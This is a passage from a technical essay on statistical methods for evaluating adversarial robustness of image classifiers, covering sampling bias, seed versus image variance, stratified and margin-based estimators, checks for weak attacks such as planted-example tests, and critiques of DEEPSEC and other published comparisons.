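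A large sample does not correct for biased selection. For each of three smoothing filters, Tang and colleagues sorted the images that the filter had rescued by prediction confidence and picked more than 20,000 of them. Each filter scored 100% on its own subset because the subset contained only images it had rescued; anisotropic diffusion, for example, had rescued about 28,000 to choose from. The other two filters scored between 88.5% and 93.8% on the same subset. A reader who saw only these scores would find a lead of at least six points on 20,000 images, with a margin of error below half a point.

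To avoid this, the evaluator should draw the images before looking at any model's predictions. When computing the attack success rate, the evaluator can then exclude images that the model already misclassifies from the denominator. If images that the model classifies with high confidence are of interest, the evaluator can report a separate score for them alongside the overall one.

### How much random samples differ

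In a different, often-quoted experiment, Ozbulak and colleagues drew 1,000 of their 19,025 images at random, repeated this 10,000 times, and found that transfer success differed by up to 12.5 points between the lowest and highest draws. They conclude that even random sampling can lead to conflicting results.

Most of this gap is ordinary sampling error. For a success rate near 50%, the standard error of a random draw of 1,000 images is 1.5 points. The lowest and highest rates in 10,000 draws typically lie about 3.9 standard errors below and above the average, so they are about 12 points apart. If two papers each used a single draw of 1,000 images, their success rates would typically differ by about 2 points.

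Some ranges in the supplement are wider than this calculation predicts. For CW in the table above, the draws run from 6.1% to 18.2%, a range of 12.1 points, while the formula predicts about 8. Random drawing from a fixed set of outcomes can't easily produce a range that wide, so these ranges need another explanation.

### Tuning the attack on the images that score it

An evaluator usually has to adjust an attack's step size, loss function or number of restarts to the defence. If the same images serve for tuning and scoring, the chosen setting looks better than it is, because part of its lead is luck on those images. For ten equally good settings whose results have a correlation of ρ, the best one exceeds the true success rate by an average of

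$$1.54\,\sqrt{1-\rho}\;SE$$

With 100 images, a success rate of 50% and ρ = 0.8, this comes to 3.4 points. If researchers tune their own attack in this way but run competing attacks with default settings, the comparison favors their attack by that amount.

The remedy is a separate tuning set. The evaluator shuffles all the indices once, then tunes the attack on, for example, the first 100 images and scores it on the next 500. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), a study of ensembles of minimum-norm attacks, separates models in a similar way, with results for 17 "train" models and 13 held-out ones. An evaluation with held-out models still needs held-out images, because an attack can also overfit a small image set.

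The rule is less strict if the goal is to refute a defence. The evaluator may then count an image as broken if at least one setting broke it, as in AutoAttack. The result is a valid robust accuracy for those images under all the settings together, not the success rate of the best single setting. Its running time includes every run.

### The million-image evaluation

In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested ImageNet models on far more images than anyone before them. They started with CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned web pictures, and removed placeholders for missing files and pictures without content, such as icons. They then computed each remaining image's local intrinsic dimensionality, which estimates how many directions its nearest neighbours spread out in. They kept the million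 images whose values were closest to the median and called this set CC1M. Because this last step deliberately removes unusual pictures, CC1M is not a random sample of CC3M.

Xie and colleagues attacked the five highest-ranked ImageNet models on RobustBench with 100 steps of their own white-box attack, PMA. CC1M has no ImageNet labels, so they measured "relative robustness", the share of images on which the attack fails to change the model's own prediction. It was above 59% on ImageNet but fell below 19% on CC1M, and the order of the models changed. They describe this as a gap between small-scale and large-scale evaluation.

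The number of images cannot explain the gap of about 40 points. Even with only 1,000 ImageNet images, a score of 59% would have a standard error of 1.6 points. AutoAttack would have needed months for the whole of CC1M, so in their supplement Xie and colleagues ran it on 10,000 images drawn at random from the set. The five models scored between 16.3% and 17.6%, practically the same as on the full set, which is a hundred times larger.

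The two datasets contain different kinds of images. An ImageNet picture shows an object from one of the thousand classes, but a captioned web picture may show objects from several of them or from none. The model still has to choose a label, and its top two probabilities are probably close enough that a small change can swap them. This explanation fits the pattern in Ozbulak and colleagues' table, though Xie and colleagues did not compare the models' confidence on the two datasets.

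They acknowledge the mismatch and also tested CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions and so doesn't need ImageNet's classes. Its accuracy on CC1M fell from 73.7% to 21.2% with a perturbation budget of only 1/255. They didn't repeat this test on ImageNet, and it included none of the five defended models, so it doesn't show how much of those models' 40-point drop comes from the mismatch.

CC1M is evidence that a RobustBench score doesn't carry over to other images. To check whether a gap between two datasets comes from sample size, an evaluator can attack random samples of the same size from both. If the gap remains, it comes from differences between the images, and testing more of them won't close it.

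### Stratified samples

Ozbulak and colleagues suggest removing the images with the highest and lowest prediction confidence to make results more stable. This reduced their largest gap between random draws from 12.5 to 7.6 points. But it also changes what the score measures. Without the top and bottom quarters, PGD's average success on AlexNet falls from 34.2% to 30.1%.

Stratified sampling gains precision without leaving any images out. The evaluator divides the whole set into groups, or strata, draws at random within each, and weights each group's score by its share W_h of the set. If each group contributes images in proportion to its size, the variance of the total score is

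$$\frac{1}{n}\Big[p(1-p) - \sum_h W_h\,(p_h-p)^2\Big]$$

where p_h is the robust accuracy in group h. The saving is the second term, which is large only if the groups differ a lot.

Stratifying by class is easy and guarantees that every class is in the sample, but it reduces the standard error only slightly. If class accuracies vary by 15 points around 72%, stratifying lowers the variance by 11% and the standard error for 1,000 images from 1.42 to 1.34 points.

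A cheap attack is a much better way to form the groups. The evaluator first runs it on every image in the full set. Any image it breaks counts as broken, so the expensive attack is needed only for a random sample of the survivors. If s is the share of all images that survive the cheap attack and q is the share of those survivors that also withstand the expensive one, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} = s\,q, \qquad SE = s\,\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}$$

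Xie and colleagues report that a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 scores 70.31% under 100 steps of ordinary PGD and 67.31% under AutoAttack, so q, the fraction of PGD survivors that also survive AutoAttack, is about 0.957. If an evaluator ran AutoAttack on 500 of the PGD survivors, the standard error of the estimated accuracy on the full test set would be 0.6 points, compared with 2.0 for 500 images drawn from the whole set. A plain random sample would need about 3,700 images to match that precision. At 7,000 model calls for each image that survives AutoAttack, running PGD on the full set and then AutoAttack on the 500 survivors takes about 5 million calls, compared with 47 million for AutoAttack on the full set.

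If the fast attack is weak against a particular defence, almost every image survives it and running it first saves almost no computation, but the estimate stays unbiased. Running the fast attack first is therefore the safest way to save computation for deterministic models. With a randomised defence, an image that the fast attack breaks once may survive the next attempt.

### Estimating robust accuracy from logit margins

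The model's output can also indicate which images are vulnerable. Logits are the raw class scores that a network converts into probabilities, and the logit margin is the difference between the two largest. Computing it takes a single forward pass. An image's input margin is the size of the smallest change that alters the model's prediction. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) call a model margin-consistent if its logit margins rank images in the same order as their input margins. For such a model, some threshold λ on the logit margin exactly separates the images that an attacker can break within ε from the rest.

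They use this to estimate robust accuracy on 10,000 test images by attacking 500:

1. Draw 500 images at random and estimate each one's input margin with a minimum-norm attack.
2. Mark an image as vulnerable if this distance is at most ε.
3. Choose the λ for which the share of the 500 images with a correct label and a logit margin above λ comes closest to their measured robust accuracy.
4. Compute the logit margins of all 10,000 images and report the share with a correct label and a margin above λ.

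No model is perfectly margin-consistent. Ngnawé and colleagues measure how well the two margins agree with Kendall's τ, which is the share of image pairs that both margins rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. For 30 of their 32 adversarially trained CIFAR models, τ was between 0.68 and 0.85, so the two margins agreed on at least 84% of pairs. Estimates for these models had relatively small errors with 500 images, and for some models 100 images were enough.

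The algorithm failed on two CIFAR-10 networks, DI0 (τ = 0.28) and XU80 (τ = 0.43). Both were trained with methods that try to enlarge the input margin directly. On each, a threshold that catches 95% of the vulnerable images also flags 83% of the robust ones, compared with 13% on one of the most consistent models. Part of the failure probably comes from the search for λ in step 3, where Ngnawé and colleagues consider only thresholds that catch at least 80% of the vulnerable images. On an inconsistent model, such a threshold also rejects many robust images, so the estimate is too low.

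Training a small network to predict input margins can improve the ranking, raising τ to 0.57 and 0.62. But this requires known margins for 5,000 training images, ten times as many as the 500 attacks that were supposed to be enough.

A cheaper repair is to let the attacked images correct the estimate. Let Gᵢ be 1 if the model labels image i correctly with a margin above λ, and 0 otherwise. The evaluator fixes λ on separate tuning images and computes

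$$\hat R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all } N} G_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{attacked } n} (X_i - G_i)$$

Survey statisticians call this a difference estimator. The second sum removes the proxy's average error, so the result is unbiased for any model, including DI0. If the margin and the attack disagree on a share d of the images, the standard error is at most √(d/n). With d = 10% and 500 attacked images, this limit is 1.4 percentage points, compared with a standard error of 2.2 for a plain random sample at a score of 50%. If they disagree on more than about a quarter of the images, using the margin can make the estimate less precise than using the attack results alone from the same 500 images.

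More recent work on the same problem comes mainly from active testing, which chooses the most informative examples for evaluating a model. Active testing is designed to reduce the number of examples that must be labelled, but the same approach can reduce the number of images that must be attacked. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) traces the field back to methods that divide examples into strata by model confidence and sample uniformly within each stratum. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) proposes a method that can be used within existing strata. It also warns that when a surrogate model supplies the estimate directly, the surrogate's errors pass uncorrected into the result, which is the weakness of the original margin algorithm.

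*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) replaces certificates, which are mathematical proofs that no permitted change alters a prediction, with a proxy test that takes less computation. It limits how often, on average, the test approves a prediction that an attacker can change. This limit holds only if the calibration images come from the same distribution as the later inputs, so calibrating only on confidently classified images would void it. The limit also doesn't hold for each class separately.

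*Fault-Tolerant Evaluation for Sample-Efficient Model Performance Estimators* (2026) proposes choosing among such estimators by judging them against an error tolerance that the user sets in advance. RobustBench models suit this check because their full-set scores are known. An evaluator could count how often the estimate from 500 images falls within, say, two points of the full-set score. An estimator based on logit margins could pass this test on adversarially trained models and still fail on diffusion-based defences, where attacks are slowest and a shortcut would save the most time.

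## Checking for errors that more images do not remove

Papers often report a robustness score with a "±" that comes from repeating the attack with several random seeds. Many attacks start from a random point within the perturbation budget, so a second run can break an image that the first run missed. The ± measures how much the score varies between runs on the same images, not how much it would vary with other images. It also doesn't account for adversarial examples that every run misses.

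### Seed variance and image variance

Let pᵢ be the chance that one run of the attack breaks image i. If an evaluator draws n new images and attacks each of them k times, the variance of the average success rate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\mathrm{Var}(p_i) + \frac{\mathrm{mean}\big(p_i(1-p_i)\big)}{k}\right]$$

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the same formula for tests of language models, which may answer the same question differently each time. The first term comes from differences between images and the second from the randomness of the attack. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls them data variance and prediction variance. More images shrink both terms, but more runs shrink only the second. With k = 1, the terms add up to p(1 − p), where p is the average of the pᵢ, so the ordinary interval for a single run already includes the attack's randomness.

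Suppose an attack always breaks 40 of 100 images, never breaks another 40, and breaks the remaining 20 half the time. The average success rate is 50%. Var(pᵢ) is 0.20, and the mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is 0.05. The standard errors, in percentage points, are:

| | 100 images, 1 run | 100 images, 5 runs | 500 similar images, 1 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the same images with new seeds | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
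| For new images | 5.0 | 4.6 | 2.2 |

A paper that ran the attack five times on the 100 images could truthfully report 50% ± 1.0, but the standard error for new images is 4.6 points. The four extra runs lowered that error by only 0.4 points, while using the same computation on 400 extra images would have more than halved it. For a fixed total of B = nk runs, the variance is [k·Var(pᵢ) + mean(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))]/B, which is smallest at k = 1. Repeating the attack on the same images makes sense mainly when the evaluator has no more images or wants to know how much the attack depends on its seed.

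Repeated runs help more in Miller's own example, where the pᵢ are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Two runs cut the variance by a third, and four cut it by half. In the example above, even an unlimited number of runs would cut it by only a fifth, because most images either always break or never do.

To get the correct standard error from repeated runs, the evaluator averages the runs for each image, then divides the standard deviation of those n averages by √n. Treating the 500 results from 100 images as independent gives a standard error of 2.2 points instead of 4.6. Miller warns against this pooling. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that carry out business tasks, avoids it with a bootstrap that resamples whole tasks, each with all 20 of its runs.

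### The rerun of DEEPSEC's one-step attack

The formula assumes that the randomness affects each image separately. Some differences between runs affect all images at once, and then the spread between runs can be far larger than the formula predicts.

DEEPSEC (Ling et al., 2019) is a software platform that reimplements many published attacks and defences so that researchers can compare them under one interface. In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform*, Carlini (2019) objected that the DEEPSEC paper has no error bars. He ran DEEPSEC's version of FGSM, an attack that takes a single gradient step, 16 times. The success rate averaged 32.7%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points.

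If two attacks had the same true success rate and this much spread, single runs would differ by more than 19 points about once in 20 comparisons. Carlini concludes that many of the pairwise differences in DEEPSEC's table of attacks would not be statistically significant. His conclusion is plausible, though he gives the spread for only one attack.

The critique doesn't say what varied between the 16 runs. An unfinished draft of it describes running the one-line script from DEEPSEC's instructions on its baseline MNIST model, which suggests that the model was not retrained each time. Plain FGSM has no random component, so the attack should give the same result every time. Randomness that affected each image independently can't explain the spread either. DEEPSEC attacked 1,000 images in its CIFAR-10 tests, and with that many images the standard deviation could be at most 1.5 points, even if every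 run had drawn new images. The cause was probably something that all the images shared, such as a network layer that behaved randomly during the test.

The average of the 16 runs has a standard error of 1.7 points, so its 95% interval is about 29% to 36%. DEEPSEC's published figure of 30.4% lies inside that interval. But Carlini's implementation of FGSM succeeded on 66% of images against the same model. More runs of the faulty code would only have narrowed the interval around the wrong success rate.

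### Counting the worst case for each image

An evaluator who runs several attacks, or one attack from several random starting points, usually counts an image as broken if any run breaks it. By definition, a model is robust on an image only if no permitted change causes an error. One verified adversarial example therefore proves that the model isn't robust on that image, even if every other run fails.

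Averaging over attacks instead lets every weak attack in the set raise a defence's score. The CIFAR-10 model that scored 89.48% under one of AutoAttack's gradient attacks and 0.00% under the other averages about 45%, but an attacker would use the second attack and break every image. DEEPSEC averaged this way and marked a defence called NAT as the best on CIFAR-10. Carlini points out that actual attacks had already shown that NAT was less robust than a competing defence by Madry and colleagues. DEEPSEC also averaged over threat models, so its 60% robustness would mean that an attacker who picks a norm at random, then an attack at random, fails 60% of the time.

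The evaluator has to take the worst case for each image before averaging, because even the attack with the best overall success rate can miss images that other attacks break. Two attacks that each break half of the images may together break anything from half to all of them.

The average over runs estimates how often a single run succeeds, while the worst case over r runs estimates the share of images that at least one run breaks, which is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ʳ. In the example with 100 images, a single run breaks 50% of them on average, but five runs together break 59.4%, because nearly all of the 20 uncertain images are broken at least once. A success rate from five restarts is not comparable with one from a single run, so the paper has to state r. The result for each image is still a yes or a no, so the ordinary interval formulas apply.

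An evaluator who has saved all the runs can work out the result for fewer restarts without attacking again. If c of N runs broke an image, the chance that at least one of r runs picked from those N broke it is

$$1 - \binom{N-c}{r}\Big/\binom{N}{r}$$

*One Success Isn't Reliability* uses this estimator for an agent's chance of succeeding at least once in several attempts. For two successes in ten runs, it gives a 78% chance of at least one success in five restarts. Averaging the estimate over the images for each r up to N shows whether further restarts would still break more images.

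### Randomised defences and retrained models

A model with a randomised defence can give a different label each time it sees the same image, so counting the worst case over repeated attempts treats chance errors as attack successes. If the model mislabels an altered image 5% of the time, the chance of at least one error in 20 attempts is 64%. An attack that tests its image after every step gets many such attempts and records a success at the first error.

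Whether this is fair depends on the threat model. If the attacker may keep trying until one attempt works, the right measure is the worst case over the permitted number of attempts. If the attacker gets only one attempt, the evaluator should fix the altered image, send it through the model again with fresh randomness, and report the average result.

The attack also has to account for the randomness while it searches, usually by averaging gradients over several draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). Averaging isn't always necessary. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024), plain PGD without averaging worked extremely well against randomised ensembles whose networks shared an architecture and had ordinary training, because it found changes that fooled all the networks. A more varied ensemble could withstand it. An evaluator can't know in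 advance which case applies, so they should compare the attack with and without averaging.

Retraining adds another source of variation, because networks trained by the same method with different seeds will differ in robustness. If the standard deviation between such networks is σ_M and the evaluator tests m of them, the variance of their average score includes a term σ_M²/m, which doesn't depend on the number of images. Suppose σ_M is 1 point. A single network tested on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 images has a standard error of about 0.5 points from the choice of images, but its score has a standard error of about 1.1 points as an estimate for the training method. Testing one network gives no information about σ_M. Variation between networks doesn't matter for a claim about one particular network that others can download, but a claim that one training method is better than another requires testing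 several trained networks for each method.

### Signs that an attack is too weak

These intervals do not account for adversarial examples that an attack fails to find. Defences often cause such failures through gradient masking, where the model's gradients no longer point towards adversarial examples even though the examples still exist. Several checks can expose a weak attack, and most need only a few images.

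The simplest check is to double the number of steps, as the 2019 checklist recommends, on only the images that the shorter attack failed to break. If the attack starts at random, some of those images will break just because the second run starts somewhere else. To separate the effect of more steps from that of a new start, the evaluator can compare one run of 200 steps with two runs of 100, which take the same amount of computation. If none of 100 surviving images breaks under the longer attack, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that it would break fewer than about 3% of such images. But this shows only that the attack has stopped improving, which can happen long before it finds an adversarial example if the model's gradients are masked.

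Another check is to run the attack without a perturbation budget. An attacker who may change every pixel by any amount can turn a picture into any other picture, so a working attack should reduce robust accuracy to 0%. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of adversarial attacks in voting, found that an iterative attack with an unlimited budget still left one version of a network called ResNet-20 with 16% robust accuracy. All three iterative attacks in the study showed signs of gradient masking with the usual loss function, so agreement between similar attacks is weak evidence that any of them works.

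#### Planting an adversarial example

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed a harder test. They modify the defended model so that an adversarial example certainly exists for each image, then check whether the attack finds one:

1. Take a test image and create random altered versions of it. Some lie well inside the perturbation budget and others exactly on its boundary.
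2. Pass all of them through the defended network without its last layer, and record the output.
3. Train a new last layer that puts the original and the inner versions in one class and the boundary versions in the other. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the original attack on this two-class model, starting from the original image. Every boundary version is a valid adversarial example, so failing to find any shows that the attack is too weak.
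5. Repeat this for many images. The share on which the attack succeeds is the test score, and the pass mark is 95%.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, and 11 of the evaluations failed. One defence had a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%, but its designers' attack found the planted example for only 4% of images because a programming error let some layers of the network keep adapting during the attack. After they fixed the error and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack got a perfect test score and the defence's robust accuracy fell to 1% or less. Another defence used a detector to reject altered images, but the original attack ignored the detector. An attack that accounted for it reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

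Failures this large show up with few images. An attack that truly finds 95% of planted examples would miss five or more out of 20 only about 0.3% of the time.

The test can still pass a bad evaluation. One of the two that passed used a sound attack but gave it the model's predicted label instead of the true label, so on some misclassified images the attack corrected the model's mistake. The two-class model has no misclassified images, so the test could not reveal this error. In the other, the planted examples were so easy to find that random guessing found more than 75% of them. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore run a random search with about as many attempts as the attack makes model calls, and they trust a high test score only if random search does much worse. They also found four improved attacks that broke the defences they targeted but still failed the test. A failed test means that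 a better attack might lower the reported robustness further, even if it is already very low.

The procedure assumes that the network ends in a linear layer, as most do. Designers of other kinds of defence have to build their own version.

#### Indicators from the attack's own records

The planted-example test shows that an attack is weak but not why. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, list six signs that an evaluator can compute automatically, each with a remedy:

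| Indicator | When it raises an alarm | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or its computation fails | Replace the faulty component's derivative with a simple approximation |
| Unstable predictions | The loss varies by 10% or more at 100 random points very close to the image | Average the loss over random draws |
| Silent success | The attack passed through an adversarial example but returned a different image | Save the best image found |
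| Incomplete optimisation | The last 10 steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Use more steps or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | The result fools a simplified copy of the model but not the model itself | Include the whole defence in the attack |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails without a perturbation budget | Change the loss function |

The evaluator checks the first two on a small random subset before starting the full attack, and stops to repair the attack if there is even one alarm. The evaluator then checks the finished runs for silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure. If the attack still fails without raising these alarms, the evaluator runs it without a budget on a small subset.

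Pintor and colleagues found silent success in the PGD code of the four most-used Python attack libraries, which returned the last image of the search even if an earlier one had already fooled the model. Incomplete optimisation affected the evaluations of two published defences, whose designers used only 7 and 10 PGD steps. Pintor and colleagues stress that a failed attack that triggers none of their indicators does not prove a model robust, because the indicators cover only known failures.

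### The case of Ensemble Everything Everywhere

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defence in *Ensemble everything everywhere* has most of these problems. It adds random noise and shifts to each picture, so they tested it with the version of AutoAttack for randomised models, which runs two gradient attacks with averaging. Only one small CIFAR-10 network was tested on the full 1,024 images. The headline score of about 72% on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training (training on attacked images) was measured on 128 images, and the score of 48.16% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, was measured on 512.

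The reported CIFAR-100 score has a margin of ±2.65 points. The standard error for 512 images is 2.2 points, so this margin is about one standard error. A 95% interval would be about ±4.3 points.

Their tables also show how much the counting rule matters for a randomised defence. Next to each "adversarial accuracy", they list lower figures for the two attacks:

| Model | Images | Adversarial accuracy | Lower of the two attack figures | Best earlier model |
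|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | 1,024 | 64.06% | 44.53% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, with adversarial training | 128 | 78.13% | 72.65% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, without adversarial training | 512 | 48.16% | 37.32% | 42.67% |

They describe adversarial accuracy as the model's accuracy when it is run again on the attacked images. The lower figures probably count an image as broken once an attack has succeeded on it, as AutoAttack normally does. For a deterministic model, the two figures would be equal. Both claimed leads of about five points disappear under the stricter count. The higher figures are defensible for an attacker with a single attempt, but such an attacker would look for an image that fools the model reliably, while AutoAttack may save one that fooled it through a single lucky draw.

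Fort and Lakshminarayanan switched off parts of their method in turn and concluded that it was very likely not masking gradients by accident. *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2024) came to the opposite conclusion. It reports a 60% pass rate for this defence in the planted-example test, far below 95%. In the corrected version of the paper, from February 2025, attacks adapted to the defence reduce its robust accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100.

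They used only 100 images and ran the attack 10 times, and their ± covers only the variation between runs, which is smaller than the sampling error. For 14 survivors in 100 images, the Wilson interval runs from 8.5% to 22.1%. The original 48.16% has an interval from 43.9% to 52.5%, so the two intervals are more than 20 points apart. Testing all 10,000 images with AutoAttack would have narrowed the original interval to about ±1 point without bringing it closer to 14%. A better attack on 20 images would have been more informative, because a defence with 48% robust accuracy would correctly classify three or fewer of 20 attacked images only about 0.2% of the time.

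The first version of the re-evaluation also erred, but in the opposite direction, reporting robust accuracy near zero. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that the attack exceeded its perturbation budget. The code ran up to 20 rounds, and each round started from the previous round's altered image instead of the original. The largest pixel change grew from 8/255 after the first round to about 16/255 after the second and 24/255 after the third, and it could reach 160/255. Zhang and his co-author Florian Tramèr acknowledged the mistake.

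An attack can thus make a model look less robust than it is, but only if its "adversarial examples" differ from the originals by more than ε or contain invalid pixel values. To rule this out, the evaluator measures the largest difference between each final image and its original and checks that all pixel values are valid. This takes almost no computation, so it makes sense to do it for every image. Code separate from the attack should do the measuring, since PGD in this case enforced the limit correctly within each round.

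Fort still disputes how weak the defence is. He reports a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 under attacks that stay within the budget, but for a stronger model than the demonstration version that Zhang and colleagues attacked. His figure therefore doesn't contradict the 14%, and it is still far below 48%.

He also argues that some successful attacks change what the picture shows. At a lecture, he showed the audience an altered picture of a house that the model classified as a road and an altered picture of the sea that it classified as a mountain, and most people agreed with the model. If an attack changes the correct label, the image should not count as an error. Two selected pictures and a short list of answers can't show how often this happens. To measure this, an evaluator could show people a random sample of the successful attacks, mixed with unaltered pictures, and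 let them choose from the full list of classes.

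## Comparing the success rates of two attacks

Papers that introduce an attack usually claim that it succeeds more often than older ones. The evidence supports this claim only if both attacks were tested on the same task and the difference between their success rates is larger than sampling error can explain. Published success rates often come from different tasks, and no statistical test can correct for that.

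### What has to match

The evaluator has to run both attacks on the same model and images, with the same norm, perturbation budget, query limit and goal (either any wrong label or one particular wrong label), and tune them with equal effort. Most of these conditions can change a success rate by several points on their own.

The choice of model can matter most. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) collects published results for 20 attacks that work without the model's weights. One of them, PPBA, succeeded on 96.6% of images against ResNet-50 but on only 67.9% against Inception v3, with the same ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

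Success rates also depend on the norm and the attack's goal. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) introduced *Square Attack*, now the query-based part of AutoAttack, which alters randomly placed squares and keeps each change that brings the model closer to an error. Against Inception v3, it failed on 0.3% of images with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and on 7.1% with an ℓ2 budget of 5. In *On the Design of Black-box Adversarial Examples*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2019) ran an older attack called ZOO on ImageNet pictures. It succeeded 90% of the time when any wrong label counted and 78% of the time when it had to produce a particular one.

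The query limit can reverse which of two attacks has the higher success rate. In *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) tested two versions of their SimBA attack on 1,000 ImageNet images. Plain SimBA changes one colour value of one pixel at a time, while SimBA-DCT changes coarse patterns across the whole image. In targeted attacks, SimBA-DCT needed a median of 4,854 queries and SimBA needed 7,038, so SimBA-DCT succeeds more often when the limit is low. With a limit of 60,000 queries, SimBA-DCT fails on about 2.5% of images and SimBA on none.

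Equal tuning effort is harder to define. In *Performance Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) observe that some attacks have one best setting for all perturbation sizes, while others need different settings for small and large perturbations. They use each attack's best setting at each size, because a real attacker could find it in a simulation beforehand. But this favours whichever attack the evaluator tried with more settings. It is fairer to give both attacks the same number of trial settings, or the same computing time, on separate tuning images.

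### One attack, two percentages

Suppose a model labels 80% of test images correctly before an attack and 50% under attack. The attack caused errors on 30 of every 80 images the model had labeled correctly, so its success rate is 37.5%. Counting every wrong label as a success would give 50%, because that includes the 20% of images the model mislabeled before the attack. Guo and colleagues attacked only correctly classified images to avoid "artificially inflating the success rate".

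When two attacks face the same model and the same images, the choice of denominator rescales the gap between them but can't change which one is ahead. In this example, two points of robust accuracy equal 2.5 points of attack success. Between models, however, the choice can change the order. If a second model has 60% accuracy before the attack and 45% under it, the attack's success rate is 25%. That looks better than the first model's 37.5%, yet the second model classifies fewer attacked images correctly.

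### DEEPSEC's surviving images

The success rates of two attacks cannot be compared if each is calculated on a different set of images. DEEPSEC created adversarial examples on an undefended CIFAR-10 model, kept those that fooled it, and tested only these on the defended models. Its LLC attack takes a single gradient step towards the model's least likely label, while ILLC takes many smaller steps. From 1,000 images, LLC produced 134 examples that fooled the undefended model and ILLC produced 1,000.

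DEEPSEC reported success rates of 39% for LLC and 16.3% for ILLC against a model defended by adversarial training. Carlini objects that these numbers are "fundamentally incomparable" and make the weaker attack look stronger.

LLC fooled the defended model on about 52 images and ILLC on 163. If the 866 images that LLC lost at the first stage all count as failures, its success rate is 5.2%, about a third of ILLC's. This is only a lower bound because, as Carlini notes in a draft of his critique, DEEPSEC doesn't report how the defended model handled those images. The remaining 134 images are also unlikely to be typical, since images that a one-step attack can break are probably easier to break in general.

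DEEPSEC could have made a better comparison by scoring both attacks on the 134 images for which both had a working example (ILLC had one for every image). This would have shown which attack's examples transfer better to the defended model. To find out which attack is stronger against that model, an evaluator has to run both directly on it and divide each attack's successes by all 1,000 images.

### Square Attack's 92.2% and ZO-ADMM's 100%

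Mahmood and Rathbun describe each published success rate by three yes-or-no conditions: whether the altered image must receive a wrong label, whether the attack must stay within a query limit, and whether the change must stay within a perturbation budget. Their 20 attacks fall into five combinations of these conditions, and only two attacks meet all three.

Mahmood and Rathbun's main example compares two untargeted attacks on Inception v3. They report a success rate of 92.2% for Square Attack and 100% for ZO-ADMM, by Zhao and colleagues. ZO-ADMM estimates gradients from queries and keeps shrinking the change to the image. The two rates are not directly comparable, because Square Attack's rate counts only images changed by an ℓ2 distance of at most 5, while Mahmood and Rathbun list no limit for ZO-ADMM. An attack with no limit should eventually succeed on every image. Carlini argues that the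 meaningful result for such attacks is the distance they needed.

The example makes a valid point, but the original papers differ from it in several details:

| | *Back in Black* | Original paper |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, success rate | 92.2% | 92.9% (7.1% failures) |
| Square Attack, query limit | none | 10,000 |
| ZO-ADMM, success rate | 100% | 98% when it reads class probabilities, 100% when it sees only labels |
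| ZO-ADMM, perturbation budget | none | 0.05 per pixel value (ℓ∞) |

Square Attack uses class probabilities, so it should be compared with the version of ZO-ADMM that also uses them, which had a 98% success rate. The label-only version starts from an image that the model already assigns to a wrong class and moves it towards the original, so a wrong label counts as success only if the final image is also close to the original.

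A closer comparison is possible because Zhao and colleagues set an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05. With that limit, Square Attack succeeds on 99.7% of images against Inception v3 and ZO-ADMM on 98%, which reverses the order. This still doesn't prove that Square Attack is stronger, because Zhao and colleagues used only 100 images, of which ZO-ADMM failed on two, and the two papers used different images.

### Curves of success against perturbation size

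A success rate at one ε is one point on a curve of success rate against ε, and the curves of two attacks can cross. On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues found that this happens with BIM, which repeats small gradient steps, and a version of BIM that adds momentum. The momentum version did better at smaller ℓ2 distances, and BIM did better beyond the crossing, where both success rates were close to 100%. Two papers that use different distances could therefore correctly report opposite rankings. Most of the attack papers that Wu and colleagues surveyed compare attacks at one or a few points.

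The same problem affects comparisons of models. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, 2019) proposed replacing single scores with curves, and *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) showed that the choice of threshold and the choice of norm can each heavily bias a ranking. The later paper recommends curves as the standard tool, but warns that they take a lot of computation for large models and datasets.

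A minimum-norm attack gives the whole curve in one run. With a fixed-budget attack, the evaluator can start at the smallest ε and, at each larger ε, attack only the images on which the attack has failed so far, since a change that fits within a small budget also fits within a larger one. For the same reason, the success rate on a correct curve never falls as ε grows. Carlini found that DEEPSEC reported less success on MNIST with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.6 than with 0.2, which is a sign of a faulty evaluation.

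To summarise crossing curves in one number, Wu and colleagues fit a polynomial to a few points and compute the area under it. The fit is unnecessary if a minimum-norm attack has measured the distance rᵢ for each image. Up to a largest perturbation size E, the area under the success curve is exactly

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(0,\;E-r_i)$$

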